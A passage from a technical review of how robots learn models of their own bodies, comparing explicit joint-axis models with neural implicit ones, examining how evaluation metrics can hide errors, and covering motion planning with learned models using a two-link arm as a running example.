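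The method comes from neural radiance fields, a computer vision technique for reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from photographs. Usually, a program uses the densities in front of a point to calculate how visible it is. Hu and colleagues tried two standard ways of rendering and got only black images, so they made visibility a separate output of the network. Even then, training tended to get stuck on black images at first. If the arm covers 5% of the picture, a completely black prediction has an average squared error of only 0.05, and a poor guess at the arm's position can easily have a larger error. The team restarted runs that got stuck, and for the first 200 training steps they used only the middle of the picture, where the arm takes up more of the area.

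A fixed camera still sees the arm from only one side, and a small arm nearby can have the same outline as a large one further away. The solution lies in the arm's base. Its first two joints turn everything above them, so rotating the arm in front of a fixed camera is equivalent to moving a camera around an arm with a fixed base. Hu and colleagues put this into the model as a formula. Before a point X enters the network, the program undoes the rotations of the first two joints, whose angles are A₀ and A₁:

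X′ = (R_pitch(A₁) R_yaw(A₀))⁻¹ X

The network then receives X′ and only the other two joint angles.

Hu and colleagues' method uses advance knowledge of how the first two joints move the body, although they describe it as doing without such kinematic priors. Their description is true only of the last two joints. The formula supplies the type, order and location of the first two, and the camera has to point at the place where their axes meet. If damage to the base tilted one of these axes, the formula would be wrong, and the network could not correct for it properly because it does not receive A₀ and A₁.

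Like the signed distance, the model does not separate the parts of the body. To find the end effector's position, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on silhouettes of only the blue tip, then averaged the positions of the points it marked as filled.

### How each point moves with each command

The models of whole bodies described so far depend on joint angles, but some robots do not have conventional joints. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with four robots, two soft or partly soft and two with rigid links. The first was a hand moved by air pressure in 15 channels and 3D-printed in a single piece from soft and rigid materials. The second was a platform on four flexible cylinders that lengthen when motors twist them. When something presses on the platform, it deforms, and the motor positions no longer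 determine its shape. The two robots with rigid links were a commercial hand with 16 degrees of freedom and a cheap hobby arm with a lot of play in its gears.

Their model takes a picture of the robot in place of joint angles. For every point on the body, it predicts how far the point would move if the commands to the motors or air valves changed slightly. The table of these responses is called a Jacobian. On the two-link arm in the example pose, the Jacobians of the tip and the elbow contain these numbers:

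| | Shoulder turns by 1° | Elbow turns by 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Tip moves by (x, y) | (−0.61, 0.45) cm | (−0.35, 0) cm |
| Elbow moves by (x, y) | (−0.26, 0.45) cm | (0, 0) cm |

If both joints turn by 1°, the movements add up, and the tip moves by (−0.96, 0.45) cm. A Jacobian field is a function that gives such a table for every point. With x for the point, I for the image and δu for the change in the commands, the predicted movement is

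δx = J(x, I) δu

The prediction is accurate only for small changes. For an elbow turn of 1°, it is off by 0.03 mm, but for a turn of 30° the error at the tip is 2.7 cm, because the tip moves along a circle while the formula predicts a straight line. The robot therefore needs a new picture and a new field after each small movement.

*Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, describes the training. Twelve colour-and-depth cameras film the robot for two to three hours. The robot carries out a random command within safety limits set by a person. Once it has stopped moving, all the cameras take a picture. The command then changes by a random amount, and the cameras take another. An existing program compares the two pictures from each camera and estimates the optical flow, which is how far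 the contents of each pixel have moved.

At each training step, the program picks two of the twelve cameras. From the first camera's picture, the network predicts a density, a colour and a Jacobian for points along the second camera's rays. The program shifts each point by J(x, I) δu. It then combines the points on each ray into one position before the shift and one after, giving little weight to empty space and to points hidden behind others. The displacement between these two positions in the second camera's image is the predicted optical flow, and the loss is its squared difference from the observed flow. Two further losses compare the predicted colours and depths with the second camera's picture. The depth loss is optional but speeds up training. After training, the model needs only one ordinary camera.

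The network learns which command moves which part of the robot without labels for either. When Li and colleagues coloured each point according to the commands that affect it, the fingers of the hands showed up in different colours. The method assumes nothing about the robot's material or motors, but it does assume that small changes in the commands have proportional effects and that these effects can be worked out separately for each point. Li and colleagues compared it with a network that predicted the movement of points without these assumptions, and found that the assumptions were essential for predicting movements and commands absent from the training data.

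The picture also has to contain enough information to determine how the robot will respond. Li and colleagues give the example of a walking robot filmed from outside, where the camera may not show whether a foot is touching the ground. The same command to the leg moves the body if the foot is on the ground, but only the leg if the foot is in the air, so they suggest adding touch sensors. Because the training pictures show the robot at rest, the model also does not represent swinging or other effects of speed.

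### Joint axes combined with a picture

Chen and Tan went back to an explicit model but included the robot's appearance, so the model can draw the robot as well as calculate where its parts are. It represents the body as small, soft-edged coloured blobs called Gaussians, and uses 190,731 of them for the real six-joint arm. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour, opacity, and a label for the link it belongs to. When a link moves, its blobs move with it.

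The movement comes from screw axes. The screw axis of a hinge is the line in space that the hinge turns around, and that of a sliding joint is the direction of the slide. Chen and Tan record every axis once, with the robot in a reference pose in which all the joints are at zero. The position of link l at joint angles q₁, q₂ and so on is then given by the product-of-exponentials formula:

T_l(q) = exp(ξ̂₁q₁) exp(ξ̂₂q₂) ⋯ exp(ξ̂_kq_k)

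Here the matrix ξ̂_j contains the axis of joint j, and the matrix exponential exp(ξ̂_jq_j) is the rotation around that axis by the angle q_j. The product runs over the joints between the base and the link. It moves a point from its position in the reference pose by rotating it around the axis of the joint nearest to it, then around the next axis towards the base, and so on until the base is reached.

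On the two-link arm, the reference pose is straight along the x axis, with the shoulder axis at (0, 0), the elbow axis at (30, 0) and the tip at (50, 0). Two turns produce the example pose. The first, 60° around the elbow axis, moves the tip to (40.0, 17.3). The second, 30° around the shoulder axis, moves it to (26.0, 35.0), the same position as in the first section. The elbow axis stays at (30, 0) in the calculation even though the real elbow moves, because the shoulder's turn comes last and moves everything beyond the shoulder.

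To find the axes, Chen and Tan moved one joint at a time and measured the position and orientation of the end effector 6 to 25 times for each. When a single joint turns, the end effector travels round a circle whose centre lies on that joint's axis. The tip of the two-link arm in the previous section did this when only the elbow moved, and its circle was centred on the elbow axis at (30, 0). The calculation uses only the change between two measurements, so the shape of the arm beyond the joint and the way the marker is attached cancel out. A least-squares formula gives the axis directly, without a training loop.

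The link labels come from pictures. When only joint 3 turns, only the parts beyond it move. A blob that moves with joints 1, 2 and 3 but not with joint 4 must therefore belong to the link between joints 3 and 4. The procedure failed for one link of a simulated seven-joint arm because that link is a nearly uniform cylinder that turns around its own centre line and looks the same at every angle. Chen and Tan had to mark that link in the images using a segmentation program and a description supplied by a person.

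The fitting also requires calibrated cameras, outlines of the robot in the images, joint readings, and the order in which the joints connect. The links must be rigid. Chen and Tan leave two cases to future work: robots with closed chains, such as parallel robots, and robots that bend continuously. The model lacks surfaces hidden in the reference pose, and shadows in the original pictures stay attached to the blobs when the arm moves. Neither problem affects the calculated positions.

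The assumptions behind this form keep the number of unknowns small. In a separate simulated experiment, Chen and Tan estimated all seven axes of the arm at once. Each axis needs four numbers, two for its direction and two for its location. Another 12 numbers describe how the marker sits on the arm and how the measuring system's coordinates relate to the model's. Six of the total are redundant because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, which leaves 28 + 12 − 6 = 34 unknowns. Each measured pose supplies at most six constraints, so the fit needs at least six poses. The solutions were unstable with four poses, and with eight the error on new poses was below a millimetre. When Chen and Tan added noise of 1 mm and 0.25° to 16 measured poses, the error rose to 2.75 mm.

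### Using internal sensors alone

Most of these systems need a camera or a marker outside the body, at least for training, but the starfish robot relied on its own tilt sensors. Chen and Tan also cite *Machine learning-driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology* (2023), in which Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin infer a robot's structure from its internal sensors.

Joint encoders are not enough for this, because they don't measure lengths. Motion sensors on the links can supply the missing information. If each link of the two-link arm has a gyroscope, which measures speed of rotation, both gyroscopes register a turn of the shoulder, but only the one on the second link registers a turn of the elbow. A program can work out that the elbow comes after the shoulder by looking for readings that change together. An accelerometer can then provide the length. If the shoulder turns steadily at 2 radians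 per second, an accelerometer at the elbow, 30 cm away, measures an acceleration of 1.2 m/s² towards the shoulder, compared with 0.6 m/s² on an arm half the size.

Such a model takes in a stream of sensor readings, is fitted using the relation between them, and outputs a skeleton with connections and axes. It assumes that the links are rigid and the sensors are suitably placed. The readings do not include a link's thickness or the shape of its casing, so a robot that has to squeeze past an obstacle would need to get that information elsewhere.

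Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, used a single first-person camera mounted on a robot with 12 degrees of freedom to learn a model of how the robot moves, without prior knowledge of its shape or joints. Such a model can be used for walking, where the movement of the whole body matters most, though it does not give explicit joint axes as Chen and Tan's does.

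### What speaks for each form

For a rigid robot with working encoders, the case for an explicit model is strong. The explicit model used eight measured poses and the implicit one several thousand, which is a large difference even though the eight came from a simulator and the models do different jobs. An explicit formula also continues to hold outside the range of the data. Chen and Tan tested every joint of their simulated arm between 4° and 61° beyond the angles covered during fitting, and the model still drew the arm intact. A network has no comparable guarantee outside its data. When somebody attaches a 5 cm stick to the two-link arm, an explicit model needs one number changed, whereas an implicit model has to learn from new recordings.

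But somebody has to choose the structure, and data cannot correct a wrong choice. Fitting rigid links to the soft platform would produce lengths and axes that look reasonable but correspond to nothing in the machine. Li and colleagues point out that the state of a deformable body has infinitely many dimensions, so an engineer has no obvious short list of numbers to write down. An implicit model is the practical choice for such robots, and also for a robot that needs the full outline of a body nobody has drawn.

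The Cornell team's argument about inspection has weakened since 2006. Chen and colleagues can turn their network's output into a complete three-dimensional picture of the arm in about 2.4 seconds, and a person can compare it with the real arm. Li and colleagues' coloured fields show which command drives which finger. A person looking at such a picture would notice a missing gripper, but probably not an elbow axis 5 mm out of place. An explicit model includes the axis as a number that can be compared with a measurement. That number can still be wrong, as Chen and Tan found with the axes they had estimated from images.

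The other argument, that a network predicts only the quantity it was trained on, still holds. Newer networks predict something more general, such as the space the whole body fills, from which a program can calculate many other quantities. These do not include forces or balance, which a simulated skeleton with masses does provide.

Most of these systems mix the two forms. Hu and colleagues' network contains two joints written by hand, and Li and colleagues' contains a rule of proportion. Chen and Tan combine axes that a person can read with nearly 200,000 blobs, too many to read one by one. An engineer with a new robot can therefore write down the parts of the body that are known and fixed and let a network learn the rest, although damage can change parts that seemed certain.

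## Measuring the model against the real body

Suppose the two-link arm learns lengths of 33 and 17 cm for links that really measure 30 and 20 cm. The model has the right total length but puts the elbow in the wrong place. When the arm is straight, it predicts the tip's position exactly. When the elbow bends, the 3 cm excess in the first link and the 3 cm shortfall in the second point in different directions and no longer cancel. At an elbow angle of b, the predicted tip is off by

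tip error = 6 sin(b/2) cm

whatever the shoulder angle. This comes to about 1.0 cm at 20°, 4.2 cm at 90°, and 6 cm with the elbow folded completely.

The result of a test therefore depends on the poses in it. The average error is 0.5 cm if the elbow angles are spread evenly between −20° and 20°, and 3.8 cm if they are spread over the full circle. This model would pass a test that used only nearly straight poses, although one of its lengths is 10% too large and the other 15% too small.

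### What each measure misses

The most direct check compares the learned lengths with ruler measurements. It reveals both 3 cm errors in any pose, but it works only for an explicit model. Each measurement must also run from one joint axis to the next, and the axes usually lie inside the casing.

Another check compares the model's joint axes with the true ones. Chen and Tan use two numbers for each axis, the angle between the estimated and true lines and the shortest distance between them. The wrong model of the two-link arm has its elbow axis at (33, 0) instead of (30, 0) in the straight pose, so the angle is zero and the distance is 3 cm. Turning a joint by b about an axis displaced by d shifts everything beyond the joint by 2d sin(b/2). With d = 3, this is the formula above. Both numbers are needed, because the angle alone would not reveal the elbow error, and the shortest distance is zero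 for any two lines that cross, even if they point in quite different directions. An average over all the joints hides which axis is wrong, and an error at the shoulder usually matters more than one at the wrist because the shoulder moves the whole arm.

End-effector error is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the tip. It is the obvious measure for an arm that has to reach things, and it requires only one marker. But it does not measure errors elsewhere on the body. The wrong model puts the elbow 3 cm too far out in every pose, including the straight one, where the tip error is zero. A robot that relied on this model could hit something with its elbow even if its hand reached the target safely.

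For a model of the whole body, researchers often compare surfaces. The Chamfer distance is calculated by finding the distance from each point on the predicted surface to the nearest point on the scanned surface, averaging these distances, and then doing the same in the other direction. Chen and colleagues used it for their signed-distance model and report an accuracy of about 1% of the workspace. But the nearest point may not be on the same part of the body. If the model turns a round link about its centre line by the wrong amount, the surface distance is still zero. The average also understates errors at the far end of the arm. With the elbow at 90°, the wrong model's tip is off by 4.2 cm, but the average distance between the two arms' centre lines is only about 1.1 cm, because most of the first link is in the right place.

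The Chamfer distance can also serve as the training loss. *AutoURDF* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way to produce a robot description file from scans of the moving robot. A low value on the scans used for fitting then shows only that the model fits those scans.

Silhouette overlap (intersection over union), the measure used earlier for the humanoid's body model, is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. Its value depends on the thickness of the body as well as on the error. With the elbow at 90°, the wrong model's 3 cm errors give an overlap with the real arm of about 0.55 if the links are 4 cm thick and about 0.72 if they are 8 cm thick. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, also report an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted robot pixels that are correct with the share of true robot pixels that the prediction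 includes. For a single pair of outlines, F1 adds no information because it equals 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

Pixel error, the average squared difference between two pictures, depends on how much of the picture is empty. In a black-and-white picture taken from above and covering 1 m by 1 m, the wrong model with its elbow at 90° has an error of about 0.012. If the picture covers 2 m by 2 m, the error falls to a quarter of that, although the model is no more accurate.

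The table applies these measures to the same wrong model in two poses.

| Measure | Arm straight | Elbow at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each link length | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Distance between elbow axes, in the straight reference pose | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Tip error | 0 | 4.2 cm |
| Average distance between centre lines | 0 | 1.1 cm |
| Silhouette overlap | 1 | about 0.55 |
| Pixel error, 1 m picture | 0 | about 0.012 |

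Scores of this kind are hard to interpret without a baseline. Chen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used two simple ones. One predicts a random recorded pose, and the other predicts the recorded pose with the most similar joint angles. In Rezvani and colleagues' tests, random selection had an error of 0.028 and the look-up 0.010, while the trained models had errors between 0.0054 and 0.0064 after noise removal. The trained models were clearly better than the look-up, but by less than a factor of two.

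Many studies convert pixel error to decibels using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). This is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared error when brightness runs from 0 to 1, so higher is better. Hu, Yu and Tan (2025), in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, used PSNR and two other measures of picture quality to test a model made of coloured blobs. Its average PSNR was 31.22 dB on 2,000 test pictures of a simulated arm, but only 28.70 to 30.30 dB in four example poses. They attribute the gap to the test set, which included poses with only small joint movements. When they removed the limits on the joint angles, the model reproduced the end effector least precisely. This part matters most for reaching, but it covers few pixels.

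### Two models that draw almost the same pictures

Ning Tan, a co-author of that work, later examined with Xu Chen whether good picture scores mean that a model's joints are right. Their comparison, introduced in the first section, used a simulated seven-joint Panda arm, so the simulator supplied the true joint axes.

Chen and Tan estimated one set of axes from pictures. For each joint, a program had 30 training pictures in which only that joint had moved. It tried six starting directions for the axis, kept one based on its image loss, and then adjusted the axis together with a score for whether each blob moves with the joint. The other set came from the end link's measured positions and orientations at 6 to 12 angles of each joint. Chen and Tan then put each set into the same model, with the same 9,935 blobs, link labels and cameras, so any difference in the predictions had to come from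 the axes.

| | Axes from pictures | Axes from measured poses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in axis direction | 0.459° | 0.045° |
| Mean distance from the true axis | 7.477 mm | 0.419 mm |
| PSNR on a white background | 0.55 dB lower | 0.55 dB higher |
| PSNR on a black background | 0.19 dB higher | 0.19 dB lower |
| Mean error in predicted end-effector position | 34.19 mm | 2.49 mm |
| Distance left inside the model after solving for a target | about 0.03 mm | about 0.03 mm |
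| Mean miss when the arm carries out the solution | 7.636 mm | 2.280 mm |
| Targets reached to within 5 mm | 29 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

A gap of 0.55 dB means that one model's squared pixel error is about 13% larger than the other's, but its error in predicting the end effector is almost 14 times as large. On a black background the ranking reverses, and the model with the worse axes gets the better picture score, although neither the arm nor its predicted movement has changed. The likely reason is contrast. If a light grey edge with a brightness of 0.8 is drawn in the wrong place, each wrong pixel adds a squared error of 0.04 against white and 0.64 against black, so changing the background changes which mistakes affect the score most.

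The distance left after solving is also a poor guide to how far the arm will miss, since the solver succeeds equally well with either set of axes. With a cruder solver, the distance left was larger but nearly the same for both models, about 2.3 mm, yet the arm missed by 3.161 mm with the better axes and 30.708 mm with the worse ones.

The picture-based model's prediction error of 34 mm is much larger than its 7.6 mm miss with the first solver, probably because the tests covered different poses. Chen and Tan drew the 200 poses for the prediction test from the full range of every joint, but the solver's 200 targets lay in a box of 25 by 50 by 35 cm. As with the nearly straight two-link arm, the more limited test probably made a poor model look better.

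The comparison was not entirely even. Chen and Tan had refined the blobs' link labels with the picture-based axes in place, which may have improved the picture scores of the model with those axes. The other model's axes came from measurements of the end link, and the later tests used the same kind of measurement. The picture score is still a poor test of the joints, since someone who had only the pictures would have seen two nearly equal models.

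Success at a task can also hide the difference between the models. With either model, the robot completed all 50 trials of picking up a ball, carrying it and putting it down. The mean error at the grasp was 13.18 mm with the worse axes and 2.78 mm with the better ones. The ball had a radius of 20 mm and could end up as much as 40 mm from its goal on the table, so the task was too easy to show which model was more accurate.

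On a simulated four-legged robot, the picture-based model left a slightly smaller distance after solving than the other model (0.144 micrometres against 0.198), but its median foot error during walking was much larger (79.15 mm against 8.35 mm). Chen and Tan also calculated the image loss using the simulator's true axes. For three of the twelve joints, all in the lower legs, the true axes gave a higher loss than the picture-based ones, so more training on those pictures would not have corrected those three axes.

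### Bodies that the recordings leave undetermined

Sometimes several body models fit the recordings equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not show which is correct. Symmetry is one cause. For example, Chen and Tan needed outside help to label a cylindrical Panda link. A painted stripe along the link's side would remove the ambiguity.

Another cause is that cameras do not see every surface. A silhouette shows only an outline, so it may never reveal a hollow in the side of a link. If the test pictures come from the same viewpoint as the training pictures, a model that treats the hollow as solid scores no worse. The error may not affect reaching, but it matters if the robot has to fit that side of its body around an obstacle.

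A single camera also cannot determine the size of the body. *Metric, inertially aligned monocular state estimation via kinetodynamic priors* (2025) describes the general problem that a reconstruction from one camera may differ in size from the real object by an unknown factor. An arm with links of 60 and 40 cm, placed 2 m from the camera, produces the same outlines and joint readings in every pose as the 30-and-20 arm at 1 m. Turning the base gives the camera new views of the arm but does not reveal its size, because the larger arm turns in the same way.

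The scale has to come from something of known length. Hu and colleagues used the camera's fixed position relative to the robot. If the true distance were 1.05 m and the program assumed 1 m, it would calculate link lengths of 28.6 and 19.0 cm for the two-link arm. The silhouettes would still match, but the predicted tip would be 2.4 cm short with the arm straight. Chen and Tan used a square marker with 38 mm sides. If the target's size is unknown, the software has to solve for the scale too, as in *A Certifiably Correct Algorithm for Generalized Robot-World and Hand-Eye Calibration* (2025).

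A robot can also get the scale from its own body. *3D Mapping Using a Lightweight and Low-Power Monocular Camera* (2025) describes a climbing robot with a camera in its gripper. The camera's estimate of its own movement lacks a scale, and the movement calculated from the robot's limbs provides one. This works only if the limb lengths are already known, so a robot that is still learning them cannot use this method.

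Limited movement can also make a quantity impossible to determine. *Robot Hand-Eye Calibration using Structure-from-Motion* (2023) shows that a robot that can move only on a flat floor cannot work out its camera's height from its movements, though it can work out the camera's orientation and the scale under suitable conditions. The robot would have to tilt or climb to find the height.

Errors in two quantities can also cancel. If the shoulder encoder of the two-link arm reads 1° too high and the camera's coordinates are rotated 1° in the matching direction, the predicted tip position matches the measured one in every pose. Chen and Tan therefore fixed the encoders' zero points in their main calibration experiment. When they let the fit adjust the zero points too, the error on new poses rose from about 0.001 to 0.028 mm. This increase is harmless in a noiseless simulation, but it shows that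 an extra adjustable number can make a fit worse.

Even with a finished model, a picture may not determine the pose. Hu, Yu and Tan gave their model two pictures of the simulated arm and had a program search for the joint angles. The angles it found produced pictures that matched the originals, but one joint was off by 0.079 radians (about 4.5°) and two others by more than 2°. The researchers suggest adding views from other directions.

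### Errors in the reference measurements

The measurements used as ground truth also contain errors. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the merged depth scans were nearly perfect, but the laboratory scans were noisy because the sensors were imprecise, the calibration was inexact and there were few views. A model with exactly the right shape would still show an error against the laboratory scans, and it would score worse than a model that had learned to reproduce a constant fault in the cameras.

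Hu and colleagues scored their arm's model on 2,000 silhouettes not used in training, and they name this reliance on flat images as a limitation. They did not measure the arm's three-dimensional shape. To illustrate the predicted shape in three dimensions, they compared it with the arm's CAD model, which is not a measurement of the arm as built.

The silhouettes can be wrong too. When Rezvani and colleagues replaced the plain background with leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment, the outlines from Hu and colleagues' colour filter overlapped with the true ones by 0.15 to 0.25. A trained segmentation network raised this to between 0.67 and 0.71, which still left many wrong pixels in the reference silhouettes. In separate tests, Rezvani and colleagues added blur and two kinds of random noise to the pictures, and the error of the resulting body models rose three- to fivefold.

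Markers are more precise, but someone has to align their coordinates with the model's. Chen and Tan did this with 20 calibration poses of their real arm, separate from the test poses. If the alignment is off by half a degree, a point 50 cm from the base appears 4.4 mm out of place even when the model is perfect. The median error they report for the learned model of this arm is only 6.4 mm, so the model may be more accurate than that figure suggests.

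The squares of independent random errors add. If a model is typically off by 4 mm and the marker reading by 3 mm, the measured error is typically 5 mm, since 4² + 3² = 5². Averaging repeated measurements reduces the marker's random error but not the error from a misalignment, which is the same every time. Comparing two models against the same reference is more reliable than relying on either model's measured error alone, though an error in the reference can still bias the comparison toward one of them.

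### Whether a robot can estimate its own error

All these references come from outside the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a robot cannot observe its own body from outside, the way it observes its surroundings. It can still look for signs that its model is wrong.

Disagreement among several models fitted to the same recordings is one sign of error, and in the starfish robot it correlated moderately with true error. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the models can all share the same error. For example, if the assumed camera distance is 5% too short, every model comes out about 5% too small. The models can also share an error if they all have rigid links and the robot's real links bend.

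Another check is to leave some recordings out of the fitting and test how well the model predicts them. Chen and colleagues set aside 5% of their poses for testing, or about 390 on the real arm. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training data. But a random sample covers the same range of poses as the training data and contains the same camera errors. When Chen and colleagues trained a network only on tip positions, its reaching errors were much higher for targets far from the training examples, which an average over a random sample would hardly show. The picture-based Panda model also did well on pictures it had not seen, so testing on new data does not help much if that kind of data barely depends on the joint axes.

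Some robots estimate whether they can do a task instead of checking their model of their body. A press release from Technische Universität München, *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), describes a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera pictures and verbal instructions into movements. When the robot is unsure what to do, it stops and waits for a person to help, and the researchers use these situations for further training. This is useful for safety, but a robot could be sure it can do a familiar task even when its model of its arm is off by a centimetre.

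A robot can detect some errors in its body model without a camera or a ruler by touching the same point in two different postures. Suppose a peg with a touch sensor stands at (26.0, 35.0), and the two-link arm touches it once with the elbow at 60° and once at −60°. From the joint readings, the model with lengths of 33 and 17 cm puts the peg at (28.6, 33.5) the first time and at (23.8, 37.1) the second, almost 6 cm away. The peg has not moved, so the model must be wrong. But if both learned lengths were 10% too long, the two predictions would coincide at (28.6, 38.5), and the robot would need an object of known size, or a known distance between two pegs, to detect the error.

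## Planning movements with the learned model

To plan a movement with a self-model, a robot has to solve the inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put its hand at the target. It usually also needs a series of poses that lead there without a collision. Standard solvers exist for this when the model is explicit. A neural network can't be rearranged to give the angles directly, so a program has to search for them.

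### Following the gradient to a target

During training, a program changes the network's weights to reduce an error. During planning, it freezes the weights and changes the joint angles instead.

The equations of the two-link arm can stand in for the network. Suppose the arm is in the example pose, with a = 30°, b = 60° and the tip at (26.0, 35.0), and the target is at (20, 38), 6.7 cm away. Let D be the squared distance between tip and target. At this pose, D falls by 10.0 cm² for each degree that the shoulder turns and by 4.2 cm² for each degree that the elbow turns. The program changes each angle in proportion to its slope:

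new angle = old angle − η × (slope of D for that angle)

The constant η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.4, the shoulder in the model turns by 4.0° and the elbow by 1.7°, which brings the tip to within 3.2 cm of the target. The program then recalculates the slopes, and a second step in the model reduces the distance to 1.5 cm before any motor moves.

The signed-distance network for the four-joint arm does not return the position of a tip, so Chen and colleagues instead defined the error as the sum of the signed distances at points sampled on the surface of a ball 4 cm across. Adjusting the joint angles to reduce this error brings some part of the arm to the ball. To make the end effector touch the ball, they added a term for the end effector's predicted position. A search of 500 steps took about 3 seconds when any part of the arm could touch the ball and about 5 seconds when the end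 effector had to.

Gradient searches can get stuck. If the two-link arm lies straight along the x axis and the target is at (40, 0), a small turn of either joint only moves the tip sideways. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the search stops 10 cm from the target, although the arm could reach it by folding its elbow. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues started from thousands of poses at once. In *High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning*, Schulze and Lipson (2023) started from the robot's current pose so that the steps of the search could serve as the path to the target. They found that the search could stop too early when the starting pose was far from the target.

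The program also needs a single point to steer when reaching with a hand. For the humanoid, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model of the left hand and averaged many points in space, weighting each by its predicted density. This average shifts smoothly as the joints turn, which a gradient search requires. An unweighted average of the points above some density cut-off would jump whenever a point's density crossed the cut-off.

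### Finding a way round obstacles

A planner has to check the whole movement as well as the final pose. The two-link arm can reach (26.0, 35.0) with its elbow bent to either side. Suppose it has to switch between these two poses near a thin post at (29.8, 40.1). Both poses clear the post by about 6 cm, but if the joints turn steadily from one pose to the other, the arm is straight halfway through, with its tip exactly at the post. To avoid the post, the arm would have to swing aside at the shoulder, bend its elbow the other way, and then swing back. *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a vision-language model control a robot, with separate checks for whether the arm can reach the end pose and whether it can follow the path there.

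Several teams have used a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) to find such paths. The tree starts with the robot's current pose. The program picks a random set of joint angles, finds the closest pose in the tree, and takes a small step from that pose towards the random one. It then uses the self-model to test whether the body would overlap an obstacle in the new pose, and adds the pose to the tree if there is no overlap. Occasionally, the program steps towards the target instead of a random pose. When a branch reaches the target, the poses along it form the path.

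To test a pose, Chen and colleagues sampled points on the obstacle's surface, added up their signed distances, and rejected the pose if the sum was at or below a small threshold. Applied literally, this rule can miss a shallow collision. If the values at four points on a block are −1, 4, 9 and 12 cm, the first point is 1 cm inside the arm, but the sum is 24 cm. Using the smallest value instead would avoid the problem, and Schulze and Lipson's rule for a density model is similar. It rejects a pose if the density at any sampled point in the obstacle reaches a threshold.

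The choice of density threshold affects safety, because a threshold that is too high removes the outer links from the predicted body, and a planner could then drive the forearm into an obstacle without detecting a collision. For Schulze and Lipson's simulated seven-joint arm on a rotating base, the network predicted mostly low densities, even though the arm is solid, and the highest were in the base. The network's predictions are less certain for the outer links because the position of each one depends on every joint before it.

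Chen and colleagues tested their planner on 100 simulated tasks. The four-joint arm had to touch a ball with its end effector while avoiding a 20 cm cube placed 40 cm above the arm's base. They used RRT*, a variant of RRT that also shortens the paths it finds. For 95 tasks, the planner returned a path that was free of collisions according to the model. When the simulated arm followed these paths, it reached the ball without a collision in 92 tasks.

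Three failures in 95 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 9%. The failures may have come from errors in the predicted shape, or from collisions that happened as the arm moved from one checked pose to the next. (If a straight two-link arm turns its shoulder in steps of 10°, its tip moves almost 9 cm at a time, so the program can miss a thin post between two poses.) The count also leaves out safe movements that the model wrongly rejects. A model with links 2 cm too thick would rarely lead to a collision, but it would rule out gaps that the real arm could pass through. Such mistakes could explain some of the five tasks without a path. The test used a single block in a fixed position and a model trained on nearly perfect simulated scans. For the real arm, Chen and colleagues show examples of successful movements but no success rate.

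### Reaching trials on real robots

Hu and colleagues used both methods on a real four-joint arm, with models learned from silhouettes. They used a gradient search to make the tip follow a three-dimensional spiral, and an RRT to move the arm around obstacles whose positions and sizes they supplied. In the RRT, the whole-body model checked for collisions and the model of the tip guided the search. These demonstrations show that the models were good enough to plan with, but Hu and colleagues don't report a success rate or measure how far the tip strayed from the spiral.

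A person placed a small night-light at different positions on a table, and the program adjusted the seven joints of the humanoid's left arm to bring the centre of the hand to the light. The centre of the hand came within 100 mm of the light in 44 of 50 trials, and the mean closest distance was 51.3 mm. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 mm limit because physical tests had shown that the hand, about 140 mm long and 115 mm wide, could switch on the light at that distance.

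That limit is sensible for switching on a light but loose for testing a body model, since a hand that ends up 9 cm to one side still passes. It is also unclear what the 51.3 mm distance refers to, because Chen and colleagues write of the "optimized hand centre", which could mean the centre measured on the robot or predicted by the model. If the model predicted it, the distance only measures fit within the model, and the light coming on is the only evidence about the real arm.

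In a harder task, the arm started at the robot's side and had to reach the light through a round hole, 200 mm across, in a board. An RRT used the models of the whole body and the hand to check for collisions with the board. The hand came within 100 mm of the light in 10 of 14 settings, and its mean final distance across all 14 was 89.3 mm. Chen and colleagues do not separately count contacts with the board, so these results measure only how well the hand reached the light. With 14 settings, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%.

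### How feedback and easy tasks hide errors

In open-loop control, the robot calculates its commands from the model and carries them out without checking the result. In closed-loop control, it takes measurements as it moves and uses them to correct the next command.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson tried both on the arm they had modelled in 2019. The arm had to pick up objects at specific places on the ground and drop them into a container. According to Evarts, it succeeded in 100% of trials when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but in only 44% when it relied on the model throughout. She does not give the number of trials. The self-model had an error of about 4 cm, so most of the difference must come from the feedback. The closed-loop trials alone could easily have made the model seem much better than it was.

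In the first section, the two-link arm's model had a second link of 22 cm instead of 20, which left the tip 2 cm short of the target at (26.0, 35.0). Suppose a camera measures this miss, and the robot aims 2 cm beyond the target to compensate. The model then gives angles of about 30.0° and 60.3°, and the real tip arrives within 1 mm of the target, even though the second link in the model is still 10% too long. This kind of feedback works as long as the model gets the direction of each correction roughly right, so reaching the target this way is weak evidence that the model's lengths are correct.

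Chen and Tan tested feedback on their real six-joint arm, using a marker on the end effector to correct its movements. The learned model's median error fell from 6.2 to 4.3 mm, and 12 of 14 movements improved. That is slightly better than the nominal model's 4.8 mm without feedback, but a fair comparison has to give both models feedback or neither. When neither had feedback, the nominal model was more accurate. Feedback cannot remove errors in the marker readings, because the robot corrects its position to match those readings.

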